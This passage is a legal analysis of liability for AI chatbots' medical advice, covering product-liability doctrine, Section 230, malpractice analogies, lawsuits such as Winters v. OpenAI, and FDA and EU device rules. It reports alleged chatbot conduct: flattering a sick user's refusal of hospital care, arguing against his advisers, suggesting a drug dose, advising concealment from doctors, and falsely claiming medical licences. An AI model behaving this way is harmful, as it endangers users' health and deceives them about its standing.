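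The plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* relied on cases about aeronautical charts. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Every figure on the pilots' chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach used different scales and appeared to use the same one. The Ninth Circuit held in 1981 that the chart, made by Jeppesen, was a defective product. In 1985 it upheld a verdict against Jeppesen over another chart, which accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

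The court in the mushroom case reconciled these decisions by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools that people use directly to find their way. It said the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. The judges added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

A chatbot can fall on either side of this line within a few minutes. If the man asks what the symptoms of a heart attack are, he gets something like an encyclopedia entry and has to match it to his own body. If he writes that he is 58 and has had a tight chest since nine o'clock, and asks whether to go to hospital, the software does the matching for him, which is much closer to reading a compass. The chart cases also suggest that a developer could not escape liability by blaming the medical websites on which it trained the model.

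The comparison is also limited because Putnam had bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and had not written it. The court said little about what the authors might owe. A chatbot's developer is harder to describe as a mere publisher, because nobody else wrote the answer.

The EU's Court of Justice has decided a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the court held that a newspaper containing bad health advice is not a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes software but still excludes mere information, so European judges will probably have to make a similar distinction between the two.

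### Section 230 and free speech

Developers have two defences that depend on treating the answer as a publication. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". For example, it protects a forum whose users post dangerous remedies. AI companies will probably invoke Section 230, according to the National Law Review.

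Companies will probably struggle to use Section 230 as a defence, because the model composes its own answers. Lanphear, who has professional reasons to favour the defence, thinks it may have limited application to AI health advice. The law's sponsors have said they don't believe it covers generative AI. Courts have also been narrowing its protection for older services. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore not protected. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had again rejected the defence and sent three cases against social media companies to trial. The defence would have the best chance where a chatbot searches the web and repeats someone else's page word for word.

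The First Amendment defence is less settled. Character.AI compared the suit against it to failed suits over music, films and video games. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. That left the question open, and the company's motion did not rest on Section 230, so ArentFox Schiff overstates the ruling when it describes it as a rejection of both the First Amendment and Section 230.

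OpenAI now faces the same dispute in a Florida federal court, where a widow is suing it over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. The company answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her reply, that free speech can't shield the company, is covered in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Any ruling on the speech question would be worth reading, though the duty question is different when a stranger commits the crime and the victim never used the software.

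Even if the output is speech, the developer may still be liable. Courts have long allowed patients to sue doctors whose only fault was what they said. In 2018 the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it named malpractice suits as a traditional way for states to regulate professional conduct. A plaintiff who can present the AI's answer as medical care has a reply to a First Amendment defense that the mushroom hunters lacked.

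OpenAI has already won one case on publication principles. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the host's defamation claim, partly because the warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist could check the story and did not believe it for long, but someone who asks about a tight chest in the evening has no comparable way to check the answer.

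### The advice as a professional's work

Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, made the fullest argument for comparing AI advice to a professional's in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019). In her view, professionals are useful because they speak for a knowledge community, whose members share training and agreed ways of testing what is true. Clients seek advice because they lack this knowledge, so they cannot judge what they are told. Malpractice law, licensing and informed consent exist to make it reasonable for them to rely on the advice. Clients depend just as much on advice from software, so Haupt argues that the same values should guide the law.

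A chatbot has no licence and no patients, which counts against judging its advice as a professional's work, but less than it might seem. Malpractice claims usually require a doctor-patient relationship, but some courts have looked at reliance instead. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner telephoned a hospital doctor about a woman with signs of infection, and he said the woman did not need to be admitted. She died three days later. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the doctor could owe her a duty even though he had never met her, because he could foresee that others would rely on his decision.

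Courts have dealt with unlicensed practitioners for a century. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held him to the standard of the licensed doctors whose work he was doing. It also held that the missing licence did not prove him negligent, because any injury he caused came from poor treatment, not from the lack of a licence.

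The general rule on professional skill gives a developer a better reply. Under the 1965 Restatement, someone who takes on professional work must use the profession's normal skill unless he has represented that he has less. A company that says its chatbot is not a doctor makes that kind of representation. How much this protects the company depends on what the chatbot says in the conversation, and Lanphear warns that answers that conflict with the terms of use could undo the disclaimer.

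The harder problem is that malpractice law applies to a professional's decisions, and nobody at the company made a decision about the man's message or even read it. A court could compare the answer with a competent nurse's and hold the developer liable for any shortfall, as it would hold a clinic liable for its nurse's mistake. But the developer would then be liable for every substandard answer, however carefully it had built and tested the system, which is effectively strict liability. It would also lack some of the protections doctors have, such as California's cap on damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, which covers only licensed providers.

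### A middle standard from pharmacists' duties

Pharmacists may be a better comparison than doctors. They don't usually diagnose, they see many people briefly, and courts once regarded them as little more than suppliers of pills. Over the past forty years, some courts have held that pharmacists owe patients limited duties, and one proposal in the legal literature would extend those duties to chatbots that advise on drugs.

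Courts have recognised pharmacists' duties to customers in specific circumstances. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania pharmacy supplied migraine suppositories with instructions to use one every four hours but no maximum. The patient used dozens and was poisoned. The court held that the pharmacist should have checked the instructions with her or her doctor, and the jury put 65% of the fault on the pharmacy. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the pharmacy's computer recorded the customer's allergy, and the pharmacist overrode its alert. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn, weighing how foreseeable and likely the injury was against the burden of a phone call. Indiana's Supreme Court held in 1994 that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a Massachusetts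 pharmacy that had chosen to list a drug's side effects was liable for leaving out a serious one.

Together, these decisions would require a chatbot to act on danger signs it has been told about, to detect a worsening pattern, and to give complete warnings if it gives any. The burden would be small, since the software would not even have to use a telephone. A court could also apply this standard without deciding whether the developer practises medicine.

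The comparison with pharmacists has two weaknesses. Many American courts still refuse to impose a general duty to warn on pharmacists, and a developer could cite those cases in its defense. A pharmacist's duty also begins with information she already has, while much of the skill in triage is getting information from the patient. The pharmacy cases therefore help the man if he mentions pain in his jaw and the chatbot ignores it, but they help him much less if he doesn't mention it because the chatbot, like the nurse in the original example, never asks.

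### *Winters v. OpenAI*

In San Francisco in July 2026, Scott Winters, a pastor, filed the first suit to test these theories on something close to triage. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), written for him with two other organisations, is dated 21 July, and ArentFox Schiff gives that as the filing date. But CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) and Quartz (2026) reported that he filed on 22 July.

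This is Winters's account of what happened. He was in his mid-fifties and had spent years being passed between doctors for bowel and prostate trouble. He started using ChatGPT-4o in June 2024 for geography, politics and Bible study. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and it told him when to seek medical attention and to consult a healthcare provider. It gave such advice less often as he asked more about his health and uploaded lab results and X-rays.

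On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell. On 8 June he had a much worse one while preaching and had to stop the service. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. He went home, took leave, and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner, because moving made him feel faint. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and that resting in the recliner was right. On 10 June he could not get back from the bathroom. He sent it a photograph from the floor, and it explained how to scoot to his chair. It later told him he had not had nearly enough episodes for them to count as serious, and suggested that it would take another eight to ten.

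When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, the AI system called his choice "incredibly brave". It drew on his faith throughout. In the hours before he collapsed, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it answered that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut problems.

On the morning of 13 July, Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. He had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung arteries by blood clots, which usually come from veins in the leg or pelvis. Long periods of sitting make such clots more likely. His doctors attributed the embolism to immobility, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

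Tech Justice Law makes eight claims on his behalf, and they draw on nearly every classification available.

| Claim | What it treats ChatGPT-4o as | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | A product | Software may not be a product in California; he needs a plausible safer design |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | A product | Would he have acted on a better warning? |
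| Negligent design | Something a company made, product or not | Proving that OpenAI was careless |
| Negligent failure to warn | The same | Carelessness, and the effect of a better warning |
| Negligence based on breach of licensing laws | Unlicensed medical practice | One of the two laws took effect after he was injured |
| Unfair competition | A business practice | Leads to refunds and court orders, not damages for the injury |
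| Negligent undertaking, against Sam Altman | Safety work that Altman personally took over | Proving that he did so, and that it mattered |
| Invasion of privacy under the state constitution | Interference with his mind | Stretches privacy law to cover persuasion |

The fifth claim relies on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach of duty. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. The claim cites two statutes. The first forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing the care. It came into force on 1 January 2026, almost six months after Winters's embolism, so a violation could hardly have caused his injury. The second bans practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI could use the reasoning of *Brown v. Shyne* to argue that Winters's injury resulted from bad advice and not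 from the lack of a licence.

Parts of the complaint seem to have been written for other plaintiffs. The paragraph on consumer expectations is about chatbots that encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, and several claims cite sections of California's code on suits on behalf of the dead. His lawyers can amend these parts. The lists of defects suit his case better. They include the chatbot's flattery, its humanlike manner, its memory of past conversations and its habit of prolonging them, all of which fit *Garcia*'s description of flaws in the app rather than in the ideas it expresses.

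Quartz quoted OpenAI's public reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor, and CBS News reported the company's position that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has joined the case to other suits in San Francisco under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. No ruling on Winters's claims had been reported by early December 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers an April decision to let a federal case proceed alongside the state ones, but that decision was procedural and did not resolve any question of liability.

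### What Winters would have to prove

Whether there was a breach depends heavily on which answer the jury looks at. On 8 June a trained crew saw Winters in person and found him stable, so it is hard to call ChatGPT careless for saying something similar that evening. But by July he had told it about weeks in a recliner and repeated near-faints, and he had a new tenderness in his groin. A competent nurse would probably have thought of a clot, and a pharmacist's duty to act on known danger signs would apply too.

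The complaint's main proposal for a safer design is that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation, as it does when users ask for copyrighted lyrics. This seems a poor choice, because a man whose chatbot stops answering may well still not see a doctor. The October 2024 answer about his thigh is more useful to his case, because it suggests that the same model could recommend a doctor when a symptom called for one. OpenAI would say the answer also shows that he had been told to see a doctor.

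For the negligence claims, his lawyers point to what OpenAI knew. They allege that Altman cut months of safety testing to a few days, and that the company's published safety summary had listed emotional over-reliance and health uses as areas needing more research. The complaint also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies. That study is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July 2025, because ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026 and Winters was using an earlier product.

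Lanphear thinks causation may be the developer's best defence, and this case shows why. Winters claims that the advice kept him in the recliner, where sitting still caused the clots, and that it kept him away from doctors who would have found them in time. His own doctors said that his dizziness might have come from a series of smaller embolisms before the big one. If so, he may already have had clots when he first sat down, and the recliner cannot have caused those. OpenAI can add that he was too dizzy to move much anyway. But the doctors' theory strengthens his second claim, since a hospital scan in June might have found the clots.

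California, unlike some other states, does not compensate a patient for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%. Under the second account, Winters would therefore need expert evidence that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. That looks easier to show for a visit in late June than for one on the morning of 13 July, a few hours before he collapsed.

He must also show that he would have gone. His congregation urged him to, and his wife, who is a registered nurse, was in the house. He had not been impressed by doctors since 2022. OpenAI will ask why he would have obeyed a chatbot if he ignored all these people. His answer is that he trusted the chatbot more than them, and that it argued against them whenever he passed on what they said. He has unusually good evidence for this, because a jury can read several hundred messages, including the ones in which he repeatedly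 asked whether he was safe to stay at home. In the case of the nurse on the telephone, a jury would have to choose between two memories of a call.

Winters's own fault could reduce or eliminate his damages. Under California law, a jury reduces a plaintiff's damages by his percentage of the fault, even in product cases. If it valued Winters's losses at $2 million and found him 40% responsible, he would receive $1.2 million. In Florida, where he lives, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing for ordinary negligence. His last church was in North Carolina, which bars a negligent plaintiff from recovering in negligence and does not allow strict liability in product cases. If he was living there when he was injured, OpenAI has a strong incentive to argue that North Carolina's law applies.

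The jury's view of the user's fault will depend partly on how the court classifies the advice. We expect readers of a book to use their own judgment, so someone who relies on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms is taking a risk, but we do not usually blame a patient for believing a doctor who told him not to worry. Lanphear notes that courts have been sceptical when a company invites people to rely on its product and then calls their reliance misuse. A system that remembers the user's symptoms, names a disease and writes him a recovery plan strongly encourages him to rely on it.

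### The other medical-advice suits

*Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, filed two months before Winters's suit, has simpler facts. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died in May 2025 after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. His parents allege that ChatGPT warned him the mixture was dangerous and then suggested a dose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports OpenAI's response that Nelson was using an earlier version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The pharmacist comparison fits this case best because Nelson had told the chatbot what he had taken, and under *Cottam* a defendant who gives a partial warning can be in a worse position than one who gives none.

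Two more suits followed in the autumn. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medicines and doses.

The other suit concerns Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on 27 October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug, and so was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that she went from 400 milligrams a day to nothing, and that no court has yet tested whether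 this contributed to her death.

A written schedule is easier to connect to an injury than weeks of reassurance, because jurors can compare the doses it set with the doses she took. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors. If they can prove that, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that she should have asked a doctor.

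## What do device, licensing and product laws already require?

In every lawsuit described so far, the judge would have to work out the standard of care from older cases about charts, mushrooms and pharmacists. A legislature or regulator could write the standard instead, but medical device law, licensing law and Europe's new product liability rules do not set a maximum rate of under-triage. Device law would demand the most evidence of accuracy, but regulators have so far not applied it to consumer chatbots. The American statutes that do cover chatbots mostly govern how a chatbot describes itself.

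### Why the FDA leaves consumer chatbots alone

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and that can include software. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes through the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
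- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health-care professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The man with chest pain is not a health-care professional, so a chatbot that advises him cannot meet the last two. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised on 6 January, confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, calls such software "generally device territory". Whether to call an ambulance is also a time-critical decision, and according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software for such decisions remains a device.

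Lawyers disagree about how much the January revision changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental one. Covington seems right about software for patients, because Congress wrote the exemption and the FDA cannot widen it through guidance. But Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. That document set no pass mark for triage, but it explained how a developer could show that its software works on patients.

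The FDA updated its guidance on general wellness products on the same day as its decision-support guidance. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* explains that the wellness guidance covers software that falls outside the device definition and low-risk devices that the agency chooses not to police. A sleep coach or a step counter fits easily. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that want this treatment to avoid features that imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management. A triage tool probably could not work without such features.

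Software that tells the public how urgently to seek care appears to meet the legal definition of a device, but an FDA policy dating from 2013 has kept most of it unregulated. The agency said it did not intend to regulate as devices apps that take users through a checklist of symptoms and then suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. It had rule-based symptom checkers in mind, but a chatbot developer could fairly argue that its product does the same job. Developers also rely on the word "intended". When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

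Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer should not settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer a manufacturer's intention from any relevant source, including how the product is designed, how it reaches the market and how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. Martin and Peile reason that if the company does nothing to stop them, the lack of a barrier is part of the design. A single diagnostic function can also bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage a healthy lifestyle.

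This is a good argument that the FDA could act, since OpenAI publishes its own counts of health conversations. Martin and Peile also argue that the agency should be obliged to act, which is much harder to defend. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have generally let agencies decide for themselves when to enforce. The barrier Martin and Peile want would also do some harm, because a chatbot that refused to discuss symptoms could not tell the man to call an ambulance. The closest sign of FDA action is in mental health, where, according to ArentFox Schiff, an advisory committee is considering whether generative AI tools need review before sale.

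### What approval would change in court

Device approval could leave an injured user worse off by blocking claims under state law. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's blocked artery beyond the maximum pressure on its label, and the catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law. Federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that tort duties count as state requirements. The Riegels' claims failed because they were preempted, meaning that federal law displaced them.

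The decision depended on how thoroughly the FDA had examined the catheter. It had been through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, which took an average of about 1,200 hours per application. Most devices go through 510(k) review instead, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That review took about 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had allowed state claims over a 510(k) device to proceed because the FDA had examined whether the device was similar to an older one, not whether it was safe.

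Nearly all the AI devices that the FDA has authorised went through the 510(k) process. A triage chatbot might not resemble any older device, in which case it could use the De Novo process, which is for new products of low or moderate risk. Preemption would then probably depend on how specific the FDA's conditions were.

So OpenAI cannot rely on *Riegel* to block the claims of the man with chest pain, because the FDA has not approved ChatGPT as a device. If the agency one day gave a triage chatbot premarket approval, someone in his position would lose most claims about its design and warnings. He could still sue if the developer had broken an FDA requirement, for example by releasing a different model from the one the agency approved, and state law imposed a matching duty.

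Device review can produce an error rate. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its trial set two targets in advance. The software had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 91%. The FDA's rule for later products of this type requires the manufacturer to measure both figures but sets no minimum for either. A plaintiff could cite IDx-DR as evidence that a careful developer chooses its acceptable miss rate before the trial, though an 85% target for a slowly developing eye disease would give a jury little help in deciding what miss rate is acceptable for heart attacks.

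### Laws against posing as a clinician

State legislatures have been more active than the FDA. Martin and Peile count more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, most of them narrow rules on transparency, consumer protection or children's safety.

California's AB 489, the newer of the two statutes that Scott Winters cites, prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed person. It applies to companies that develop or deploy AI, and it covers both their advertising and what the system says. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards enforce the law. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr" risks enforcement even if its advice is good. AB 489 does not cover the accuracy of advice, so a chatbot that identifies itself as software would not breach it by mistaking a heart attack for indigestion.

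Tennessee's SB 1580, enacted in 2026, bars companies from presenting an AI system to the public as a qualified mental health professional. The law firm ArentFox Schiff groups it with Delaware's HB 191 and advises health-care providers that tools which diagnose, recommend treatments or write personalised health plans may trigger such laws. Illinois went further in August 2025 with a statute that the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first to prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making outright. None of these laws limits how often the advice may be wrong.

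In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI under an older law, the state's Medical Practice Act (*Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies*). According to ArentFox Schiff, the state alleges that the company's chatbots claimed to be licensed medical professionals and that one invented a physician assistant's licence number. Commentators have called it the first state enforcement action of its kind. The allegation is about false credentials, so the state can make its case without measuring how accurate the chatbots' medical advice was.

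An injured user would have to base a negligence claim on a breach of one of these laws. Under negligence per se, he must generally show that the legislature meant the law to protect people like him from the kind of harm he suffered, and that the breach caused that harm.

If a chatbot tells the man that it is a registered nurse and that he has indigestion, and he stays at home because he believes a nurse has assessed him, he has a reasonable claim under a law like AB 489. The legislature presumably wanted to stop people from trusting software as they would trust a clinician, and that trust kept him from the hospital. His claim therefore avoids the problem in *Brown v. Shyne*, where the chiropractor's lack of a licence had not itself hurt anyone.

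If the chatbot calls itself an AI system and gives the same answer, he has no claim under AB 489. He could try to rely on the general ban on practising medicine without a licence, but *Brown* is again a problem. If the chatbot poses as a nurse but rightly sends him to the emergency department, the company has broken the law without harming him.

These statutes may also face a federal challenge. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Department of Justice to contest state AI laws that it considers onerous. The order does not repeal any state laws, so they stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

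### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has come closest to setting conditions for AI that acts without a clinician, although for repeat prescriptions, not triage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. The state promised not to take licensing action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company follows an agreed protocol. The parties signed the contract in October 2025 for twelve months, and it can be extended once by up to a year.

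The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. Complicated cases go to a doctor. The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the heart drug verapamil, which both appeared in the earlier examples of AI error.

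Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The contract does not specify what results Doctronic needs to move from one stage to the next. The company has to report how often its physicians agree with the software, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and eventually how satisfied customers are. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can advance, but gives no figure. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it becomes aware of, but the contract does not require it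 to contact patients later to check for harm. The state can cancel the contract at any time.

Utah has moved cautiously. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch. The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious.

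Out of 100 requests, that comes to six or seven renewals that a doctor questioned, about two that neither doctor approved, and roughly nine unnecessary referrals. These figures probably make the software look slightly better than it is. The physicians work for Doctronic, the sample was small, and a renewal passed if either doctor accepted it. Utah has started an independent review. On its status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

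Utah's contract with Doctronic does not require the company to carry insurance. Doctronic must have adequate financial resources and cover any claims against the state offices involved, but patients have no guarantee that there will be money to pay their own claims. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that the company says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether the company is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

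The state also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled, provided that she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Injured patients keep every right to sue, including by bringing malpractice claims against her or Doctronic.

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had told the board about the agreement only afterwards. Officials refused the next day because a physician was still checking every renewal. By August the office had set up a joint working group with the board, and the state has since added other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's.

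Utah could waive only its own laws, and the contract leaves federal law in force. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A company that tells regulators its software practises medicine will struggle to persuade a jury that it owes no professional duty. Utah's officials have also described the safeguards as "designed to replicate the standard of care", and the contract requires the software to follow most of the state's rules for telehealth providers.

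None of this applies to Doctronic's main business, a free chatbot that discusses people's symptoms, because the contract expressly excludes the company's other services. Doctronic therefore needs a doctor's approval to renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets, but not for its chatbot to discuss someone's chest pain. The company had counted more than 14 million chatbot conversations when it applied to Utah.

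### Europe's device rules and the new Product Liability Directive

The intended-purpose test in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation is more rigid than the American one, and the EU Court of Justice has confirmed that the manufacturer's intention decides whether a product is a medical device. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that a company can avoid the regulation by wording its disclaimers and product descriptions carefully, even if its software does the same work as a certified device.

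The EU's AI Act widens this gap. Medical AI usually counts as high-risk, which brings further duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy, but software that falls outside the device rules is generally exempt from these duties too. That leaves the rules for general-purpose AI, which do not require a developer to show that health advice is clinically valid. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. This might cover software made for an emergency department, but it again depends on what the developer intended. The high-risk rules require an "appropriate level of accuracy" but set no numerical threshold.

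Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest reversing the presumption, so that software that processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance would count as medical unless the developer proved otherwise. This would work well for ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's records, but would do less for someone who types two lines about chest symptoms into an ordinary chatbot.

The new Product Liability Directive applies more widely, because it does not require a product to have a medical purpose. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a frequently updated chatbot should not stay under the old rules for long.

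Under the directive, software is a product, a point Winters still has to argue in California. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a developer that knows people ask about chest pain cannot easily rely on terms of use that forbid such questions. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

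The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. This presumption is roughly the European counterpart of negligence per se. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption.

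A certified symptom checker that breached the Medical Devices Regulation would be presumed defective. A chatbot outside the regulation cannot breach it, so its developer is in a slightly better position in court despite having fewer obligations. The developer can also argue that the chatbot provides mere information, which the Product Liability Directive excludes.

European courts have considered failure rates when deciding whether a medical product is defective. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty. Patients were entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety because the devices were keeping them alive.

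The new EU directive does not apply in the UK, which still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it remains doubtful whether software counts as a product under that Act. But an English judge has treated defect as a statistical question too. In *Gee v. DePuy* (2018), patients with metal-on-metal hip replacements argued that their implants failed abnormally often. The High Court compared the risk of failure within ten years with that of other hips available at the time, and the patients lost because they could not prove that theirs was worse. Anyone bringing a similar claim over a chatbot would need to know how often it and the alternatives miss emergencies.

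## How often do symptom checkers and chatbots misjudge urgency in tests?

In tests, these systems have missed anywhere from none of the emergencies to 86% of urgent cases. The best-known figure is from a study cited by Scott Winters's lawyers in their complaint, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Much of the variation comes from the tests themselves. A judge who treated defect as a statistical question, as the English court did with hip implants, would need to know how researchers arrived at these figures before comparing them.

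### How a vignette study works

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) describes the method most of these tests follow, which Semigran and colleagues introduced in 2015. Semigran's team collected 45 patient cases from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen needed emergency care, fifteen an ordinary doctor's visit and fifteen only self-care. Two physicians separately chose the right level of care for each case, then discussed their disagreements. A researcher typed the cases into each symptom checker, and its accuracy was the share of cases in which its advice matched the physicians' answer.

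The mix of test cases can determine the score. One app in the 2015 study, iTriage, recommended emergency care for every case. It scored 33% because a third of the cases were emergencies, and it would have scored 100% on a set of only emergencies.

The mix of cases also affects the scores of apps that can recommend any of the three levels. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, re-examined the 2015 data for 11 such apps. The apps were right about 79% of emergencies, 58% of ordinary cases and 46% of self-care cases, or 61% overall. With the non-emergency cases split evenly between the other two kinds, the apps would have scored 53% overall if emergencies had made up only 4% of cases, as among the 1,000 users in the earlier example, and 65% if emergencies had made up half.

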